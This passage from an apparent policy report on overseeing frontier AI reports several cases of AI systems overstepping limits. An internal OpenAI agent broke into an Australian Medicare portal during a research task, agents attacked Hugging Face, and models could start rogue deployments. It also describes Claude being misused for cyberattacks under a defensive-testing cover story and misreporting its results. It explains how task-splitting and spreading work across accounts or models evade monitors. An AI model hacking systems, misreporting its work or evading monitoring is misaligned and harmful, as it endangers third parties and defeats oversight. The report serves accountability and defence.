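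The operators built a system that gave Claude access to hacking tools, most of them ordinary open-source software. They split each attack into small technical tasks and told the model it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on a defensive test. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

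The model also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's investigation took ten days. During that time, it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems, improved its classifiers for malicious cyber activity and began developing ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the first detection. The ten days cover only the time Anthropic took to understand the campaign after detecting it. Because Anthropic gave no start date, readers cannot tell how long the group had worked unnoticed.

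Outside specialists objected most strongly to the lack of evidence. The report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that let other defenders search their own networks for the same attacker. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who criticised the omission. Anthropic also named no victims and published no evidence for its attribution to China. Within a day or so, it corrected an early version that said "thousands of requests per second" when the company meant thousands in total, often several per second.

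Others doubted the claim of autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was using the case to win regulation that would hurt open models.

These objections cast more doubt on how much Claude did alone and who was behind the attacks than on whether someone misused it to attack real organisations. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing the misuse, since the report described its own safeguards failing. Tentler's doubt is also less convincing now, because by the following spring Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step network attack without help. But "80 to 90%" is Anthropic's estimate of its own product's work, and nobody outside the company has had the records needed to reproduce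 it.

The cover story is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone designing a monitoring system. Each small task looked like routine security testing, and the pattern appeared only when someone looked at the targets, speed and sequence of requests together. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't do that.

### What the number of bans leaves out

Threat reports describe misuse that a company caught, understood and decided to publish. They are good evidence that a certain kind of misuse happens, but not of how common it is.

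The number of accounts a developer bans does not show how much misuse it missed. If a developer closes 1,000 malicious accounts in a month, it has missed about 110 if its system catches 90% of such accounts, and 9,000 if it catches 10%. The count can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved. Repeat offenders also inflate it, since a single group that reopens its account 50 times adds 50 to the total.

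A developer can estimate how much misuse its monitoring system catches by setting up test accounts that imitate criminals. If staff set up 200 of these accounts and the system finds 150, it catches about 75% of that kind of misuse. The estimate applies only to tactics the staff thought of, and criminals may use others.

Developers can also estimate the total number of malicious accounts by comparing two sources. Suppose a detector finds 200 malicious accounts in a month, and tips from victims and police identify 50, of which the detector had already found 10. The detector caught a fifth of the accounts in the tips. If it caught the same share of all malicious accounts, there were about 1,000, and neither source found 760 of them. This method assumes that the sources are independent. If both mainly catch careless criminals, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The public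 would still learn much more from this estimate than from a count of bans.

### Misuse that the developer can't see

The account-level check in the earlier example fails if the attacker spreads 100 malicious conversations over 100 accounts, because no account will reach three flags. Anthropic reported a campaign spread across many accounts in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities by training on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. To find such a campaign, a developer has to link accounts through payment details, timing or similar prompts.

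Misuse is harder to detect when a criminal splits the work among different companies' models. The criminal could research a target with one model, write the malware with a second and draft the ransom note with a third. Each developer would see only one part, which might be harmless, and would have no reason to contact the others. Developers can share verified cases, but this helps only after one of them has recognised its part as misuse.

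Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. The developer can still run a classifier while the model is answering, but if a suspicious pattern emerges over a week, it has no earlier traffic to examine. Investigators in a case like GTG-1002 would have much less evidence.

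A developer may also sell its model through a cloud company that handles the traffic. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to ask such distributors to monitor for misuse and to share information about that monitoring. It also asks for a summary of the monitoring on each distribution channel, which should at least show which channels are unmonitored.

When people run openly released weights on their own computers, the developer cannot see their conversations. It can only collect reports of harm and search public sources for traces of misuse. Because the developer cannot change weights it has already released, the U.S. institute's advice to plan how incidents will shape future releases matters most for these models.

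Privacy rightly limits this monitoring. In the worked example, staff who opened every flagged conversation would read about 10,000 harmless ones a day, some of them about illness, debts or a marriage. The second review cuts that to about 100. The EU code's examples of monitoring methods include privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis. Anthropic described another approach in 2024, a system called Clio that groups and summarises conversations so that analysts can study patterns without reading individual chats. It helped reveal a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. But a summary can leave out the detail that would have identified a rare attack, so such a system is better suited to detecting large campaigns than a lone person with a dangerous plan.

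### Reports from outside

Outsiders can find weaknesses that the developer's own system isn't designed to detect, but testing a jailbreak breaks most companies' terms of use, and they may lose their accounts or be sued. The U.S. institute therefore recommends that companies publish a disclosure policy explaining how to report a flaw and what the company will do. It also recommends a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend people who follow that policy in good faith. Finally, it suggests giving vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

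The European Commission turns that last suggestion into a commitment. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed. This access covers the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who avoid deliberate disruption, respect users' data and follow the disclosure procedure. They can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

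The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and the company sets the criteria for choosing them. Still, the time limit gives a researcher some protection against a developer that would rather never discuss the flaw, and it gives the developer about six weeks to repair the flaw first.

Staff see problems that outsiders can't. The U.S. institute asks developers to have a formal, timely process for handling concerns from employees and contractors as well as the public. It also suggests that they keep internal records of, among other things, weaknesses in their risk management and errors in what they have told others.

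### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU code and California's SB 53 set time limits for reporting serious incidents to a government. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour limit when it takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the weights | 5 days |
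| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Under the EU code, the company sends its incident report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of the resolution. It keeps its records for at least five years. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so lawyers have one less reason to advise delay.

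The EU reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. California's 15-day period starts when the incident is discovered. A company with poor monitoring may therefore meet every deadline because it discovers few incidents. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company should have noticed one sooner.

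The two systems also differ in which incidents count. Under California's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury, and other harm generally has to reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A campaign like GTG-1002 would probably not qualify. It fits the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better, though the meaning of "serious" is open to dispute. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

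In California, companies send these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, so outsiders will learn roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not enough to check how a particular company handled one.

### The Medicare disclosure

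A 2026 case shows how long notification can take when no fixed deadline clearly applies. The breach came from an internal OpenAI model working on a research task without the usual public safeguards, rather than from misuse by a customer. But the duty to tell the victim is the same whether a criminal or the model itself caused the breach.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

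OpenAI found the breach during a review of past activity that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reported that staff checked the inbox only once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators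 would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. That is reassuring, but it depends on OpenAI's reading of its own logs, and the Australian systems detected nothing at the time that could confirm it.

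During the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, Services Australia didn't know about the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check its findings because the review was large. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later, which is how the EU code's initial and final reports work.

If the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, the first report would have been due to European officials by 17 August. But neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose system the model entered. Practice 7.3 of the NIST draft mentions "relevant third parties" and gives incident databases and other developers as examples, but not victims. Data breach laws may fill some of this gap, but they often apply only if personal information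 was exposed, and OpenAI found no sign of that here.

OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and said it should have handled its response better. It offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. The Straits Times reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The company has since published a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports, according to its *Research and releases* page.

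The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reported that the breach has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A fixed deadline in that law would address the 29-day delay. Agencies would also need a contact point for developers that staff monitor around the clock to shorten the nine-day delay that followed, because the Medicare warning sat in an inbox while the agency's security centre was operating 24 hours a day.

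## Internal control teams, boards and independent assessors

OpenAI's review of its own logs is the main evidence that the agent in the Medicare breach took no patient records. Frontier developers are often the main source of evidence about their own models, because the company that builds a model also tests it, decides whether to release it and investigates what goes wrong. By signing the White House accord in September 2026, six companies agreed to let other people, both inside and outside the company, check that work.

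### The accord's four layers

The accord is very short. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The wording that The Western Journal reproduces commits each company to four layers of control:

1. **Operating controls.** Staff monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep the models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
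2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent board committee.** Some of the company's directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

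When AI agents are monitored, for example, engineers run the monitor. The checking team compares a list of all agent sessions with those the monitor read, and investigates any difference. An outside auditor repeats the comparison on its own sample, and the board committee asks why a gap has gone unresolved for two months.

Checking only whether controls are "operating as intended" can miss serious mistakes. OpenAI had left the research model in the Hugging Face attack unmonitored, but an auditor could have truthfully reported that the monitoring worked as intended, because nobody had intended it to cover that model. To catch such a mistake, the auditor also has to assess whether the company chose the right controls, and the accord does not clearly promise to allow that.

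### Comparison with the three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide risk control into three "lines", following a model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Managers who run the business are responsible for its risks and operate the controls. Risk and compliance specialists advise those managers and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check both groups and report to the board. External auditors and regulators stand outside the three lines.

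The accord has no separate role for the specialists who advise and challenge. Its checking team most resembles internal audit, but is also supposed to make sure that problems get fixed. Internal auditors normally follow up on fixes but leave managers to make them, because an auditor who designs a fix will later have to judge it. The accord allows a company to separate checking from fixing, but doesn't require it.

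OpenAI had some of these bodies well before the accord. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

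OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fills the role of the risk specialists in the three lines model. It advises on particular decisions, which is different from checking every week that a monitor is running. OpenAI could therefore have a good advisory group and still lack the checking team that the accord describes.

A board committee also depends on what people tell it. In July, OpenAI's incident leaders missed the meaning of the agents' message board, and a committee that heard only from them would have missed it too. The promise that auditors will report directly to the committee is probably the most useful part of the accord's fourth layer.

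### Testing a model, judging an argument and auditing controls

People use "audit" and "evaluation" for at least three kinds of outside work, and each needs different access.

| Work | Question | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model, its written reasoning, earlier checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards | How the company uses and supervises the model |
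| Assessing a risk argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it and answers from staff | Facts that the company didn't collect or share |
| Auditing controls | Do the safeguards run as the company describes? | Code, logs, alerts, staff and permission to attack the safeguards | Whether the company chose the right safeguards |

Developers have the longest experience with outside evaluation of models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI reported that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model.

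These tests can miss what goes on inside the company. Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026. Two days later, agents began breaking into Hugging Face, some of which ran on a version of the same model with reduced safeguards.

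Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the developer), but the dates support it.

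Outsiders assessing a risk argument start from the developer's own report. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-known examples. For a review of a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's claims about how much AI is speeding up its research. METR judges, among other things, whether Anthropic has provided enough information to support each claim.

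Much of the evidence in that case was not public, including internal research tests, Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff use models. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on such evidence, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of its report. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

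The accord's third layer is responsible for auditing controls. Suppose a company states that its monitor reads every agent session, but it misses 1% of them. An auditor who checks 300 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the monitor missed. This calculation doesn't hold if the company picks the sessions. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a separate record, such as the log of computing jobs, because a list produced by the monitor would leave out the sessions it had missed.

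### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but publishing some of the relevant information could help malicious people or competitors. It therefore shows the information to outsiders and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions.

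*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some information and the assessors may publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

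METR is the only organization in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

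Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that they defined beforehand. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose limits on access.

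Anthropic also set out four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence means the evaluator holds no equity in the company and doesn't depend on it for money or operations. Some of Anthropic's own arrangements don't meet these conditions yet. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so it can't publish without approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review.

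### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which ITPro lists along with their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
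- **METR** plans two assessments, one of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and one of its monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the calculations inside models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

METR has a good deal of freedom within its subject. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities for the chosen run and sample checkpoints, records of the model's actions and monitoring data. Goodfire's role is less like an assessor's because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

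Apollo has published the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They are testing four claims that, as Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues, any developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
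2. Strong tests and red-teaming did not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To assess the claim about training, Apollo has to see what the graders rewarded. To assess the claim about internal use, it needs records of what agents did for OpenAI's staff, including sessions in which the monitor raised no alarm. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims.

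The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. Some of Apollo's terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to the claims |
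| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't technically provide, or that would endanger security or intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Much like a colleague's | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may comment on whether each redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo may explain how this affects its findings |

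OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. It keeps more control over information from conversations with employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can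 have a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices as credible but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The restriction on talking to employees is the most serious weakness, partly because in June and July staff noticed the agents' messages and followed an alert to the right test. An outsider free to talk to them might have learned of this.

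### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta had given METR access before the accord, when they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a study of their internal models in February and March 2026. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described Google's testing of its Gemini models as a mix of automated assessments and specialist red-teaming, and noted that much of the industry's testing still happens inside the companies.

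The companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, so early December is too soon to judge whether Google, Meta and xAI have kept that part of the accord. When they name auditors, the useful details will be the number of staff, the systems the auditors can see and who controls the final report, all of which Apollo and METR have published about their own work.

### What outside reviews have found

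Anthropic's 2025 pilot report concluded that the risk of serious sabotage by its models was very low, and METR broadly agreed. Other reviews have been less reassuring. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

The study that included Google and Meta, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was broader. Published in May, it examined the risk from agents that the four companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the main conclusion as being that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursued their own goals.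 METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

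The conditions of that visit were stricter than those OpenAI has since agreed with Apollo. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the company's devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public. Unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

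These few reviews show that outsiders, given a few weeks and enough access, can find weaknesses that the company's own staff missed. There are too few of them to establish how often a typical control fails, and there is less evidence about whether companies fix the weaknesses. An audit is much more useful to the public if the assessor returns to test the fix, but the accord contains no explicit promise of a second visit.

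### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded to Anthropic's announcement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add assessors as its models become more capable.

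A rough calculation supports him. Six people working full-time for four months have about 4,200 hours, enough to read about 25,000 records of agents' work at ten minutes each if they did nothing else. The OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. An embedded team therefore has to rely on automated searches, some of them built by the company it is assessing.

Expertise may be even scarcer than time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A team without anyone who understands how the company designs its training rewards, for example, can't audit that work.

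A small team can still do well on a narrow question, and METR and Apollo have divided the work at OpenAI into such questions. At Anthropic, one person found vulnerabilities in three weeks. Reports from teams this small are good evidence of the problems they find, but weak evidence that there are no other serious ones, because showing that requires broad coverage.

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, doesn't share Krell's doubts and called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both men work in an industry that would probably grow if outside testing became standard, so their enthusiasm for more of it should be discounted somewhat, although Krell's point about six people doesn't depend on who employs him.

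### Payment and the choice of assessor

An assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay directly for an assessment by the consulting company Accenture, led by its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. They announced a deal in December 2025 and share a business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

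By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice for a final judgement on Anthropic's safety, however good its engineers are. It could still do useful testing. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such work, and it has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests a good deal of independence, but a developer that might one day buy its assessor still has an unusual kind of influence over it.

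Non-profit funding removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on AI companies, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs that company to invite it back. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier explanation of the organisation's work, quotes a statement from METR's website that AI companies had given it non-public access and compute credits. It also describes METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements.

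The companies also choose their assessors, a concern experts raised with Reuters. Anthropic compares its scheme with banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a regulator sends those examiners, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't replace them. If a government agency or an industry fund assigned assessors and paid them from a common pool, developers would lose most of their influence over assessors, and the benefits of deep access would remain.

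### Working inside the company

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University and director of a consulting firm, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo says this might happen as auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. This conflicts with his other point, because the conversations that explain the documents also create the friendships. Companies can reduce the danger by rotating the assessors, and assessors can ask colleagues outside the developer to review their conclusions. Keeping assessors away from staff, as OpenAI largely does, protects their independence but prevents them from learning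 much of what they came to learn.

METR has worked with OpenAI for years, but so far this doesn't seem to have stopped it from criticizing the company. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack included findings that embarrassed OpenAI. However, the attack was already public, and OpenAI had asked for the investigation. A stronger test would be whether an embedded team reports a serious problem that nobody outside the company knows about.

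Close access can also affect how the model behaves. Researchers at Transluce gave a model the same tasks but varied whom it appeared to be talking to. Its answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but an assessor who uses a company account may see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Apollo and METR could check for this by repeating some tests under different apparent identities.

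### Audits without a common standard

In financial auditing, two firms that examine the same accounts work to the same published rules. Avani Desai contrasts this with AI in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article for Fortune. Desai writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses. Her description of the accord matches its text. Her remedies deserve more scepticism, because minimum qualifications and accreditation would favour established firms like hers. She acknowledges that requirements could become too expensive for smaller developers.

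Measurement is a deeper problem than the missing rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents. Even if a standard makes two assessors run the same test, the results may predict little about how a model behaves outside it.

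For this reason, it seems sensible to standardise how assessors report their findings before standardising how they test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that assessors try to verify or disprove them, then publish what they find. Readers could compare two companies' claims and see what each assessor was unable to check, even if the assessors used different methods. This works only if developers make claims that matter, because a company could get a clean report by claiming very little.

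Under the accord's first deadlines, companies are to hire auditors by 31 December but don't need minimum internal standards until 31 January. An auditor hired on time will therefore start without knowing what standards the company has to meet.

### Reporting without a veto

None of these assessors can stop a release. Even if METR publishes a damning report about Anthropic, the company can still release the model. Apollo warns in its own principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

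The assessor arguably shouldn't hold the veto. A private organisation with six people on site has no public mandate to decide what a large company may sell, and developers would probably share less with an assessor who could block their products. The board committee is a better holder of that power, since it answers for the company and also hears from the auditors. The accord gives the committee the task of making sure that problems get fixed but doesn't mention stopping a release, so each company has to grant that authority itself.

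The influence of an assessor without a veto depends heavily on when it can publish its findings. METR and Redwood finished their visit to OpenAI on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October, 72 days later. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its leaders may have had the full findings by then, but its customers and the government did not. If a publication date earlier than the planned release had been set before the work started, customers and the government could have seen the findings while OpenAI could still change its plans.

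## What studies show about compliance and reduced harm

A voluntary framework can reduce harm only if developers publish a policy and follow it, and the policy works. It is easy to check whether a policy exists. There is some evidence on whether developers follow their policies, but most of it comes from documents they wrote themselves. No published study appears to have measured how much harm the policies prevent.

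### Who has published a policy

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025. Four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty companies, ten of them from the original sixteen. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

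According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so the summit deadline probably prompted some of them to act.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, applied a stricter standard in February 2025 and found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the Seoul promise. Under that standard, a company that left out one element fails, as does one that published nothing.

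No similar review of all the signatories appears to have come out in 2026. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine companies. In July, it still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish a full framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU code, under which companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

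### Whether companies kept their White House promises

The most careful study of compliance covers the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's bug bounty programme covers its AI systems. Each of the 16 signatories earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

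The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the text but full marks in the table.

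The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content. Many companies received those points automatically because they don't make image or audio models. The four indicators involved are worth 13 percentage points of a company's total. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

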